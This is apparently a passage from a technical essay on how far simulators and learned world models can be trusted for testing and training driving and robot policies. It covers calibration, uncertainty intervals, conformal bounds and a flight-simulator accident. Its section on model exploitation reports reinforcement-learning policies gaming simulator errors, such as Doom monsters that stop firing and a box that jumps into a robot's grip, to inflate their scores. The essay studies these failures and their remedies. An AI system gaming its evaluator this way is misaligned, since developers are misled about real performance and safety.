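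Adding $\delta$ to the simple machine fixes predictions within the tested range. At an effort of 1.5 they are accurate, and they improve with more data. The estimate of $\beta$ becomes much more cautious but still misses 0.65. The trouble is that for any $\beta$ at all, the discrepancy

$$\delta(x) = r(x) - \beta x$$

reproduces the real output $r(x)$ exactly. Even unlimited measurements would reveal only the sum of the two terms, so the data cannot show how much of the output belongs to the simulator and how much to the correction. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

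It leads to wrong predictions when someone extrapolates. Suppose the car company has tested only at 10 m/s. A deceleration of 5 m/s² with a correction of 2 metres fits these tests perfectly, and so does 4.17 m/s² with no correction. If the correction stays the same at 20 m/s, the first version predicts 42 metres and the second predicts 48, but the real distance is 44 metres.

Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, and the prediction is just the simulator's output. More measurements at efforts below 4 do not improve the prediction for the simple machine at an effort of 6. The real output there is 3.0, and the simulator gives 3.4 with the fitted $\beta$ of 0.565. The true $\beta$ gives a worse prediction, 3.9, so modeling one part of the physics correctly does not ensure an accurate extrapolation if the rest is missing.

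Engineers can estimate the error better by adding what they already know about it. O'Hagan required the machine's discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as the effort rises. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a set of teaching notes, lets the discrepancy grow with $x$, which treats the simulator as more reliable at small values. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reasonably objects that quantitative conditions on the slope of an unknown error are hard to obtain. Measuring several outputs and modelling them together is often more practical, and *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) describes work in which this made the parameters easier to separate from the discrepancy. For the car, a record of speed over time would directly show the 0.2-second delay that stopping distances hide.

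The developers of a video world model can ignore half of this problem, the method's inability to recover true parameter values, because their network's parameters have no true physical values. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the approach as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting measurements, and the developers need the predictions. A team could fit $\delta$ to the differences in stopping distance between generated and real runs, then use it to correct the simulator within the tested range.

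Learned simulators are worse off than physics-based ones when they extrapolate. O'Hagan notes that one reason for wanting the physical parameters is that they should extrapolate better than merely tuned ones, and a video network has only tuned parameters.

### Carrying model error as an interval

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, use probability only for chance variation. They represent what engineers do not know, including model error, with an interval and treat no value inside it as more likely than another.

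Suppose the company knows only that the road's friction lies between two limits. For each possible friction, the simulator gives a curve showing the fraction of runs in which the car stops within each distance. The outermost edges of these curves form a probability box, or p-box, which gives a range for that fraction at each distance. For example, it might show that between 95% and 99% of runs from 70 km/h stop within 45 metres.

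The next step adds the error of the model itself. The team uses the area metric to compare simulation with measurement at each tested condition, then fits a line to the results and extends it to the condition of interest. Roy and Oberkampf use a prediction interval around the line to allow for the scatter of the results and for how far the condition of interest is from the tested ones.

Suppose tests at 30, 40 and 50 km/h gave area metrics of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 metres. The fitted line gives 1.2 metres at 70 km/h, but the 95% prediction interval reaches 3.7 metres, because three tests are too few to estimate the scatter well and 70 km/h is well outside their range. The team then moves both edges of the p-box outwards by 3.7 metres. The lower bound on the fraction of runs that stop within 45 metres becomes the fraction that stop within 41.3 metres on the most slippery road, which might be 70%.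 The range would then widen from 95%–99% to 70%–100%.

A Bayesian statistician could object that some values in the interval are more plausible than others. But treating ignorance as chance can produce a falsely narrow range, a danger that Roy and Balch (2012) set out to demonstrate. For example, ten unknown errors might each be up to 1 metre in either direction. If they are independent and every size is equally likely, they partly cancel, and their sum lies within about 3.6 metres of zero 95% of the time. If they share a cause, they could add up to 10 metres. The interval is the better choice for a claim that a car is safe, because a company will do more tests if the range is too wide to support the claim, but may stop too early if the range is falsely narrow.

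Neither method can predict an effect that appears only outside the tested conditions. For example, brakes may overheat above some speed, and a line fitted to results from slower tests would not show this. Roy and Oberkampf themselves list very large extrapolations among the cases where model-form uncertainty is hard to identify.

The National Academies concede that extrapolation has no satisfactory mathematical definition outside very simple settings, and that in problems with many parameters virtually any new case is an extrapolation. For example, with 1,000 random tests and one varying quantity, a new case falls between the smallest and largest tested values 99.8% of the time. With 1,000 independent quantities, it falls inside the tested range on all of them only about 14% of the time. The images that go into a world model vary in many ways, though many of these are related to each other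 or irrelevant to braking. A team can widen its interval as speeds get further from those tested, but it can't do the same for images because there is still no agreed way to measure the distance between them.

### Uncertainty estimates from the network itself

The spread of a video model's random runs estimates, at best, chance variation, and current models get even that wrong. *CaliBench* (2026) gave six video models, including Veo 3.1 and Runway Gen-4.5, nine scenes with uncertain physical outcomes, such as a roulette wheel, and generated 32 videos of each. It compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it should, and separately counts the videos in which the outcome is clear enough to score. The models' videos were concentrated on a few of the possible outcomes. A driving model with the same flaw might make nearly every pedestrian freeze when a car approaches, and a policy that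 handles running pedestrians badly would then look safer than it is.

An ensemble is a more direct attempt to measure lack of knowledge. Developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and check how far their predictions differ. The predictions should agree where the data are plentiful but differ where the data are thin, so developers can treat disagreement as a sign that the networks lack data there.

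Agreement is much weaker evidence. If $M$ networks predict $y_1, \dots, y_M$, their average is $\bar y$ and the truth is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - \bar y)^2 + (\bar y - y)^2.$$

The networks' average squared error is the sum of two terms, their disagreement and the error they share. Only the disagreement can be calculated without a real measurement. Suppose five networks place a pedestrian 11.9, 12.0, 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1 metres ahead, and the real one is at 11.0. The disagreement term is 0.004 and the shared error term is 1.

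The networks in an ensemble share errors because they share data and usually a design. If the recordings are confounded, every network can learn the same false link between slowing down and pedestrians, and all of them will predict it with high confidence. An ensemble can therefore reveal gaps in the data but not misleading patterns in it. The same problem arises with the simple machine if several engineers fit the same wrong formula to the same measurements and are reassured when their answers agree.

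Ensembles are also expensive. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, consider them generally impractical for video models with billions of parameters. They trained a single video model for a robot arm together with a small extra network, which reads the video model's internal activity and the robot's action. For each small patch of the compressed video, the extra network estimates the probability $q$ that the error is below a threshold. One of the penalties they used in training is the Brier score,

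$$(q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if it was not. The network can minimise the average penalty only by giving the true probability, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

On held-out recordings from Bridge, a collection of real robot runs in 24 environments, the estimates were well calibrated. For example, roughly 80% of patches with a confidence of 80% were accurate. But a network that assigned the average accuracy to every patch would be perfectly calibrated and still useless for finding errors. The correlation between confidence and actual error, which is more informative, was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for a more flexible version. A correlation of −1 would mean that confidence ordered the errors perfectly, so the estimates are a rough guide to where a video is wrong.

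Uncertainty estimates can still be useful for catching large fabrications. In one generated video, a carrot appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the network marked that region as uncertain. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real runs in unfamiliar conditions, ten each with changes to the background, lighting, clutter, target object and gripper, and generated the same runs with the video model. In their heatmaps, the uncertain regions spread as the generated videos deteriorate. They report good calibration on these runs too, but say that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the distribution of the training data.

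To use a patch-by-patch estimate for the braking car, the company would also have to work out how errors in the image change the stopping distance, because a policy may react to a few doubtful patches around a pedestrian's legs and ignore a large doubtful area of sky. Low confidence may also mean only that the pedestrian could reasonably go either way. At present such estimates are better suited to deciding what to test next. *ConfAL-WM* (2026) uses confidence similarly, to choose training data for world models.

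### Statistical bounds from paired runs

Conformal prediction starts from measured errors and needs no insight into the network. A team runs the car on a track $k$ times, generates the same runs in the simulator, and records the absolute difference in stopping distance for each pair. It sorts these differences and picks the one at position

$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of being wrong and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 pairs and $\alpha$ at 5%, this is the 95th smallest difference. If it is 1.2 metres, the difference in the next run will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

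If the next run is of the same kind as the other 99, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This argument does not depend on the simulator's structure, so the bound covers model-form error along with other sources of error. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs and a 99.9% bound at least 999, which is one reason rare failures need other methods.

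The bound applies only to new runs of the same kind as the old ones. The old and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a new policy breaks this assumption. Suppose the simulator is wrong by more than 1.2 metres in 2% of gentle stops and 32% of hard ones. The policy that produced the 99 runs braked hard in a tenth of them, which gives 5% overall. A new policy that brakes hard half the time would exceed the bound in 17% of its runs, and the original calculation would not reveal this. A company uses a simulator largely to test new policies, so it would meet this problem routinely.

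One partial remedy is to calculate separate bounds for gentle and hard stops, provided the team has thought of the distinction and has enough runs of each. Another is to collect new pairs for every new policy, which is safer but gives up much of the saving the simulator was meant to bring.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, show what such a bound requires. They used three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. The equations of motion were known, and only the camera model was learned. A network trained on 10,000 examples per task turned the physical state into a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, and a second network chose the action from that image.

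Their camera network is deterministic, so the same state always gives the same image. This let them calculate an outer limit on the states the system could reach in 20 steps from a small region of starting states, instead of sampling runs. They counted the region as verified if the outer limit lay inside the goal. They then used conformal prediction to bound the largest gap between the learned system's path and the true one, and widened the final limits by that amount.

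| Task | 95% bound on the gap | Successful regions verified without the bound | With the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car on a hill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The loss is largest for the pole because the bound is large compared with the lean the task allows. The pole may lean by up to 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians, and the bound uses up 0.093 radians of that on each side. Every region the method verified did succeed, with or without the bound, so the bound prevented no mistakes in these experiments. In return for the lost 72 percentage points, the bound provided a guarantee that would also have held if the camera network had been worse.

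The "real" system in these experiments was itself a simulation. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) also uses a simulation in place of the real system. It proves a bound on the gap over all states of a system, including those without data, but the gap is between a simple model and a more detailed simulator. Both papers establish that the mathematics works, but not how large the bound would be against a real camera.

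Modeling a camera as giving one image per state also misrepresents a street. A pedestrian at the same spot looks different at noon and at dusk, and a braking test has to include both. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) rightly objects that this approach leaves out the environmental variation that makes such systems hard to verify. But Geng and colleagues had a good reason to remove the randomness, because nobody knows what limits to set on a network's internal noise, and wide limits make the calculation useless.

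### Error across many scenarios

A single bound also doesn't show how the error varies between kinds of scene. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates the whole range of errors. Its method treats the simulator as a black box and applies when the team has only a limited number of real samples from each scenario's distribution of outcomes.

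It has two steps. For each scenario, the team uses the real samples to find a set of plausible values for the true quantity, such as the average stopping distance, and takes the value in that set that makes the simulator look worst. It then sorts these pessimistic errors across all scenarios. The resulting curve gives, for any fraction $\tau$ of scenarios, an error that the simulator should not exceed in that fraction. Because the plausible sets sometimes miss the truth, the team reads the curve at a slightly higher point,

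$$\bar\gamma\,\tau + (1 - \bar\gamma),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average confidence level of the sets. With $\bar\gamma$ at 0.87, the figure for 95% of scenarios comes from the 95.7% point.

Lin and colleagues applied this to language models that imitate people answering surveys. They took 235 questions from the World Values Survey, drew about 450 to 500 human answers to each, and generated 200 answers per question with each of four models. GPT-4o had the most stable curve, with GPT-5 mini close behind. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger errors on their worst questions. All four models beat uniform guessing on more than 80% of questions but failed on a tail of questions, which an average score would have hidden.

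The guarantee is weaker than it appears from the curves, because with 235 questions the strict version subtracts about 10.5 percentage points from the stated coverage, reducing a 95% claim to about 84.5%. The method was also very conservative with 50 human answers per question and became reasonably tight only from about 500. For a car company, 235 track scenarios would require 11,750 runs at 50 per scenario or 117,500 at 500 per scenario, and each run would cost much more than a survey answer.

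Lin and colleagues say their framework does not yet cover simulators that evolve over time or scenarios that differ from the calibration set. A team could get around the first limit by treating each complete braking run as one outcome. The second limit is the exchangeability problem again.

The method needs more than one real sample per scenario, which matters for paired tests of vehicles. If a team observes each of many scenes once and half the pedestrians step back, it cannot tell whether every pedestrian had an even chance of stepping back or whether half were certain to and half certain not to. Pairing each simulated drive with a single real drive, as in Waabi's examples, leaves the same ambiguity unless the team assumes something about how the scenes are related.

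### Refusing to answer

If no error bound holds outside familiar conditions, the simulator can at least flag unfamiliar ones and return no result. Oefinger and colleagues require this at the third of their five levels, "envelope-declared". The developers must state the range of conditions the training data covers and the run length over which responses stay valid, and the software must detect and reject anything outside those limits.

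A detector scores how unusual each input is, perhaps by ensemble disagreement or by distance to the nearest training example. Conformal prediction can then set the score above which the software refuses an input, so that it refuses, say, at most 1% of familiar inputs on average. This does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because that would require knowing what they look like. The detector may still miss half of them.

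Unusual images are also a poor indicator of unreliable results, since an odd poster on a wall may have no effect on braking. Because of the action-coverage gap, the detector also has to judge the situation and the action together, since each can be familiar when the combination is not. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedures yet exist for defining the envelope or reliably detecting departures from it.

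Refusals must also stay in the final count. Suppose the software refuses 50 of 1,000 braking runs and the car hits the pedestrian in 2 of the other 950. Dropping the refused runs gives a collision rate of 0.2%. But the refused runs are probably the strangest cases, and the company knows only that the rate in the full set of simulated runs lies between 0.2% and 5.2%. Reporting that interval gives the company an incentive to test the 50 cases.

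### Whether the gap can be measured

Oefinger and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a generative world model's gap to reality is "immeasurable", because the model produces futures for which no recording exists. This is wrong as a general statement, and it contradicts their own scheme. The scheme's highest level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes, and a lower level checks the simulator's responses against measured physical behaviour.

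A team can make a new recording for the comparison by choosing a starting scene, running a policy from it in reality, and generating the same run in the simulator from the same first image. To test how the simulator responds to given actions, the team feeds it the recorded actions, as Mei and colleagues did with their 50 robot runs. To check the result of the whole test, the policy should act in both worlds, since its reactions can enlarge or correct the simulator's errors. Repeating each run several times separates chance from systematic error. These comparisons are feasible for robots handling harmless objects and for cars braking in front of dummies, and equally so whether the simulator consists of equations or a neural network.

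Other gaps cannot be measured. Nobody can find out what a particular pedestrian on a recorded drive would have done if the car had not slowed down. A team can at most measure averages over similar encounters, and it cannot stage dangerous ones with real people. Paired testing is impractical for Waymo's tornado scenario.

Hand-built simulators face these limits too. Nobody had measured Crater's error for a piece of foam as large as the one that struck Columbia. But equations give engineers a reason, sometimes a good one, to expect a measured error to stay similar in nearby conditions. They also let engineers check at every step that a simulation obeys known laws. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey covering 163 papers on world models, makes the similar point that world models generally provide evidence that a result is plausible but don't prove that it is physically correct. Oefinger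 and colleagues' position would be easier to defend if they said that a world model's error is measurable in tested conditions and that there is little basis for extending the measurement to others.

A company can sometimes draw a conclusion despite an error that nobody can measure. In a hybrid such as OmniDreams, the pedestrian's path is an input, so the company can run the same test with a pedestrian who freezes, one who runs and one who steps back, and report the full range of results, as Roy and Oberkampf would with any unknown. If the car stops in time in every case, the company does not need to know how often real pedestrians react in each way, although it still has to validate the images and the brakes. If the result depends on the reaction, the range shows how much. This is harder with a world model that generates everything, including the pedestrian's behaviour, because the company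 may have no reliable way to set the reaction it wants to test.

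## What happens when an agent is trained inside the simulator

An error bound from paired runs holds only for new runs of the same kind, so it may not hold once training has changed how the policy behaves. A training algorithm alters the policy many times and keeps the changes that raise its score in the simulator. It keeps them whether the score rose because the policy drives better or because it reached a situation in which the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour.

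Picking the policy with the highest simulator score is enough to produce an overestimate of its safety. Suppose 1,000 versions of a policy would each avoid a collision in 90% of real encounters, and the simulator's score for each has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The score of one version chosen in advance would typically be off by about 2 points. The highest of the 1,000 scores, however, would be about 96.5%, because it belongs to the version the simulator overestimates most. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it builds each change on the last and can reach errors that would not be found by chance.

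Training also moves the policy away from the conditions in which engineers checked the simulator. Suppose a company compares 200 simulated braking runs with real ones on a track and finds only small errors. In those runs, the policy kept the car a metre from the parked vans, as most drivers do. The world model's training videos show almost no cars passing closer, and when the simulated car passes within 20 centimetres, the model tends to leave out pedestrians. A policy that drifts towards the vans therefore has fewer simulated collisions, and the algorithm reinforces the drift. The 200 comparisons are still correct, but they don't cover the conditions in which the finished policy drives, so the company has to validate the simulator again with that policy.

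### Model exploitation

Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy finds events that the model gets wrong and uses them to earn high scores that do not carry over to the real environment (*RENEW*, 2026).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the danger in terms of ranking. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the average scores of a policy $\pi$ in reality and in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

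$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi),$$

so that the worse policy gets the better simulated score. The paper proves that such a pair always exists when policies can vary continuously, unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or one of the two worlds gives them all the same score. The idea of the proof is to treat the two scores as the heights of two landscapes over the same map of policies. If some direction leads uphill in the simulator and downhill in reality, a small step that way produces the pair. If there is no such direction anywhere, the landscapes rise and fall together, and the rankings agree.

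The result still holds when the comparison includes only nearly optimal policies, so good training does not avoid the problem. But the theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversals may be tiny. Ranking a policy that scores 90.0% above one that scores 90.1% does little harm, so a simulator can still be useful even though the theorem rules out a perfectly safe one.

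*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the first clear demonstration. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network on them to predict what the agent would see next and whether it would die. Then they trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside that network.

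In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they began to form, neither of which is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber partly blamed their design, which let the controller read the world model's internal memory, as if a player could look inside the game engine.

In a version of the simulator with almost no randomness, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Agents trained there survived an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but 193 in the real game, no better than the 210 steps averaged by an agent that moved at random.

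World models have improved greatly since then, but reinforcement learning still exploits their errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a world model with 1.4 billion parameters on video of a humanoid robot, then trained policies inside it to pick up a box by its handle. One policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the box jumped into its grip. Another pulled the box towards the hand from a distance. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports almost the same fault in a different model, which attached a cube to a robot arm after the gripper had missed it.

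Confounding may explain why these errors look so similar. In most recordings, a hand that rises in a lifting pose has already grasped something, so a model can learn that the pose itself lifts the object. A policy that learns by trial and error will eventually try the pose without grasping anything.

A better model does help. Amigo and colleagues also trained policies only in a smaller world model. On each of three tasks, these policies failed all 10 real attempts, while policies that used the large model for their simulated runs succeeded in 8 or 9.

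### Pilots and flight 587

Airlines have trained people in simulators for decades, and regulators check those simulators first. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration does this. In an objective evaluation, inspectors run the simulator through manoeuvres that pilots have flown in the real aircraft, and its response must match the flight data within set tolerances. In a subjective evaluation, they compare the simulator with the aircraft over a wider range of normal flying. They repeat the evaluation every year.

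The report concerns the crash of American Airlines flight 587 on 12 November 2001. Shortly after take-off from New York, the Airbus A300-600 met turbulence in the wake of another airliner. The first officer, who was flying, alternately pushed the left and right rudder pedals to their limits. Within seconds the tail fin broke off, under about twice the greatest load its designers expected in service. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The wake had not put the aircraft in danger, and the NTSB found that the aircraft would have steadied itself if the first officer had stopped moving the pedals.

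He had practised recovering from a steep roll in American's simulator four times. Instructors told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulator then rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other. Pilots did not know that, to make sure the roll went that far, American had programmed the simulator to ignore their roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. In the wake encounters that crews of large aircraft reported between 1988 and 1999, the bank never exceeded 60 degrees and was usually 30 degrees or less.

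Six pilots repeated the exercise for the investigation. The simulated aircraft reached an average bank of between 104 and 107 degrees whether they used no rudder or full rudder. In world-model terms, action-following failed at the moment the exercise was meant to train pilots for. Trainees could learn that large rudder inputs were harmless, because the simulator never reproduced the violent response of a real A300.

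The NTSB concluded only that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to exaggerate the effects of wake turbulence, to associate it with aggressive recovery, and to develop habits that would have surprising results in flight. His rudder inputs were the probable cause, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) lists "elements of" the training programme as contributing to them, along with the design of the A300-600's unusually sensitive rudder controls.

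Some evidence also suggests that the first officer had this habit before he did the simulator exercise. A captain recalled that on a flight in 1997 the first officer responded to mild wake turbulence with rapid, full rudder inputs and insisted that the company had trained him to do so. He had taken the classroom course in March of that year but didn't do the simulator exercise until November. The classroom teaching, which encouraged pilots to use the rudder to control roll, or his own temperament may have mattered more than the exercise.

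The simulator had passed its annual evaluation two months before the crash, but the evaluation could not cover extreme rolls because manufacturers had supplied no flight data for them. American said its exercises stayed within the range of valid data, though Airbus's chief test pilot had warned in 1997 that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", which arise when an aircraft moves partly sideways. As with Crater, people used a tool outside the range for which engineers had properly checked it.

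After the crash, American Airlines stopped presenting the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet. Its instructors now freeze the simulator in the steep roll and discuss the situation before the pilot recovers. The NTSB suggested that simpler equipment, such as a simulator without motion or even a computer screen, might be safer for this training because pilots would be less likely to learn something false from it.

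The FAA eventually extended the range of conditions in which the simulators were tested. Its *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added recovery from stalls and upsets to airline pilots' training. The Flight Safety Foundation reported the FAA as saying that many full flight simulators at the time lacked the data for some of these manoeuvres. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) then set technical standards for simulating full stalls, upsets, icing, gusty crosswinds and bounced landings.

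Flight 587 differs from model exploitation because the first officer was not searching for flaws in the simulator, and American had switched off the controls on purpose. The harm to the trainee is the same, though. The NTSB calls it "negative training", which leaves people less able to perform in operation than no training would have. For a learned simulator, the FAA's solution would mean collecting real data on the manoeuvres a policy will practise before letting it practise them. This is difficult because a training algorithm finds its manoeuvres during training, whereas an airline chooses them in advance.

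### Keeping a policy away from the simulator's errors

One remedy is to make the policy pay for entering situations in which the world model is unsure. If $r(s,a)$ is the normal reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the policy trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. A stricter version, the 2020 method MOReL, ends the run when uncertainty gets too high. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar penalty to stretches of robot video that contain serious fabrications, and reports more stable training and better policies.

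Suppose the policy that drives close to the vans collides in 1% of simulated encounters and an ordinary policy collides in 3%. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.5 and uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.01, their scores are −0.110 and −0.035, so the ordinary policy ranks first. But if the world model predicts with high confidence that no pedestrian is there, both uncertainties may be 0.01. The scores are then −0.015 and −0.035, and the policy that drives close to the vans ranks first, as it would without the penalty.

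Learned simulators are often confident when they are wrong. Amigo and colleagues generated eight versions of each of 64 robot recordings and measured the ratio of the differences between versions to their error. It was 0.67 for their large world model and 0.28 for the small one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". Ensembles are also overconfident when their members share an error. Penalizing uncertainty can also discourage actions that are rare but right, such as emergency braking. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends updating a policy only where the data support the model, but warns that passing this check does not establish any real improvement.

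Developers can also keep the simulated runs short, so that errors have less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how short. Let $\delta$ be the largest error of any single step in total variation, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The simulator and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, is at most

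$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, $H$ is about 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds at ten steps per second. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends $H$ only to about 317 steps. The formula illustrates the trade-off, but it can't be used to choose a setting because nobody can measure $\delta$ for a video model.

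*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts many simulated runs from recorded images close to a critical event, such as a grasp that the current policy tends to miss, so the world model does not have to generate everything that came before. For the braking car, a run could start half a second before the pedestrian appears.

The test used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, as a stand-in for reality. A policy that had learned from one demonstration of each task succeeded 40.5% of the time, and training in the world model raised this to 69.5%. Another world-model method without these safeguards reached 50.9%, and reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO reached 44.6% with the same number of episodes. The gain comes from several changes together, including a better video model and a second round of data collection.

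Short runs don't prevent errors that happen in a single step, such as a box jumping into a hand. They also hide consequences that come after the run ends. For example, a driving policy might learn to stop for a pedestrian in a place where a lorry would hit the vehicle four seconds later.

Randomising the simulator makes it harder for an agent to rely on any one error. Ha and Schmidhuber did this by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes the world model choose less likely outcomes more often. At the normal temperature of 1.0, agents survived for 1,145 steps in the simulator and 868 in the real game. At 1.15, the simulated score fell to 918, but the real score rose to 1,092. At 1.3, both dropped, to 732 and 753, because the simulated game had become too hard to learn from. The best setting therefore made the simulator less realistic, and finding it required tests in the real game.

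Randomisation protects against a simulator error only if the random changes disrupt that error. A company that varies the friction of the road and the delay of the brakes will get a policy that tolerates variation in both. But if the world model leaves out pedestrians near the vans at every level of friction, the policy will still learn to drive near the vans.

To refit their world model, Amigo and colleagues ran the policies that had exploited it on the real robot and trained the model further on the recordings. They did this seven times, collecting 4.4 hours of data in all. In the examples they show, the box then stayed where it was. The final policy picked up the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that had only imitated human demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that the training can work, but not that it beats imitation on this task.

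*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* measured the effect of refitting more directly, in a simulated cube-handling task. The planner's success rate on the harder version rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. The paper does not establish when the exploitation returns. Each retrained policy searches the repaired model again, so a team that stops after seven rounds does not know what errors an eighth would have exposed.

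Car companies cannot refit their simulators as freely, because they cannot drive a car within 20 centimetres of real pedestrians to find out what happens. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou, the chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, argues that people's reactions to an AI driver "must be observed rather than assumed". Lou writes that without correction from reality, more simulation "may only amplify hidden errors".

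Finally, a team can test the trained policy in a separate simulator. A policy that relies on a fault in one simulator will probably fail in one built by different people using different methods. This test offers less protection if one simulator learned from the other, as ReSim did from CARLA. It also becomes less effective if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes, because the second simulator then becomes part of the training.

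### A driving policy trained in a world model

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) combined several of these remedies and put the result on public roads. Their company, comma.ai, develops openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. They compared two simulators built from recorded drives. The older, "reprojective" kind estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and shifts the image to show the view from a slightly different position. The other is a world model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute driving clips.

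Training in the world model works as follows.

1. The policy receives the last two seconds of images and chooses how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate.
2. A separate vehicle model calculates where the car goes. It varies effects such as wind and delayed steering at random.
3. The world model generates the next image. It also receives a second of video from later in the same recording, so the scene has to develop towards what really happened.
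4. The same network, which has seen that later video, predicts the path that would bring the car back to the recorded route, and the policy learns to copy it.

The policy learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator even though it was not trained to maximise a score, which is the usual cause of such exploitation. Reprojected images contain distortions that grow as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the policy learned to infer its position from these distortions instead of from the road. Goff and colleagues then added noise to the signal between the part of the policy that processes images and the part that chooses actions. The noise limits the signal to about 700 bits, which leaves little room for incidental detail.

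They then compared three policies, one of which had learned only by imitating recordings. The tests took place in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator, and in the cars of 500 users over about two months.

| Measure | Imitation only | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in its lane (MetaDrive) | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change (MetaDrive) | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
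| Path error on recordings (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of driving time in use | not deployed | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance in use | not deployed | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy that most closely matched the recordings was the worst driver, because its training had not included recovering from its own mistakes. Training in either simulator fixed this problem. The experiment covered some 40,000 trips and is good evidence that steering learned in a world model can transfer to real roads. It gives little reason to prefer the world model to the simpler simulator, because the difference in how much drivers used the two policies is small and may reflect where people drove as much as how well the system steered.

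How often people leave a system switched on measures its usefulness, but it is not evidence about safety, such as how the system behaves when a pedestrian steps out. The policies also controlled only the steering, while a conventional program with radar controlled the speed and a human driver supervised throughout.

The method would also need care before anyone used it to teach braking. The generated scene has to end as the recording did, so the simulator can change other parts of the scene to produce that ending. In one of the published examples, a traffic light turns green so that the car can reach its recorded destination. If the recorded car continued down the street, a simulated pedestrian might likewise clear the road in time, and the policy could learn to expect pedestrians to get out of the way.

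The world model also followed steering commands only partially. When the researchers commanded a drift of half a metre to one side, the generated view moved less than half a metre. The policy still kept its lane well, perhaps because it could correct its course as new images arrived, but emergency braking leaves much less time for correction.

### Whether later tests can make up for a weak simulator

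Many developers would reply that none of this matters much, because they test the finished policy separately before relying on it. Engineers optimised the rules of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, against a model and then tested them separately. Users of openpilot did not have to trust comma.ai's world model either, since they could watch the car steer and take over.

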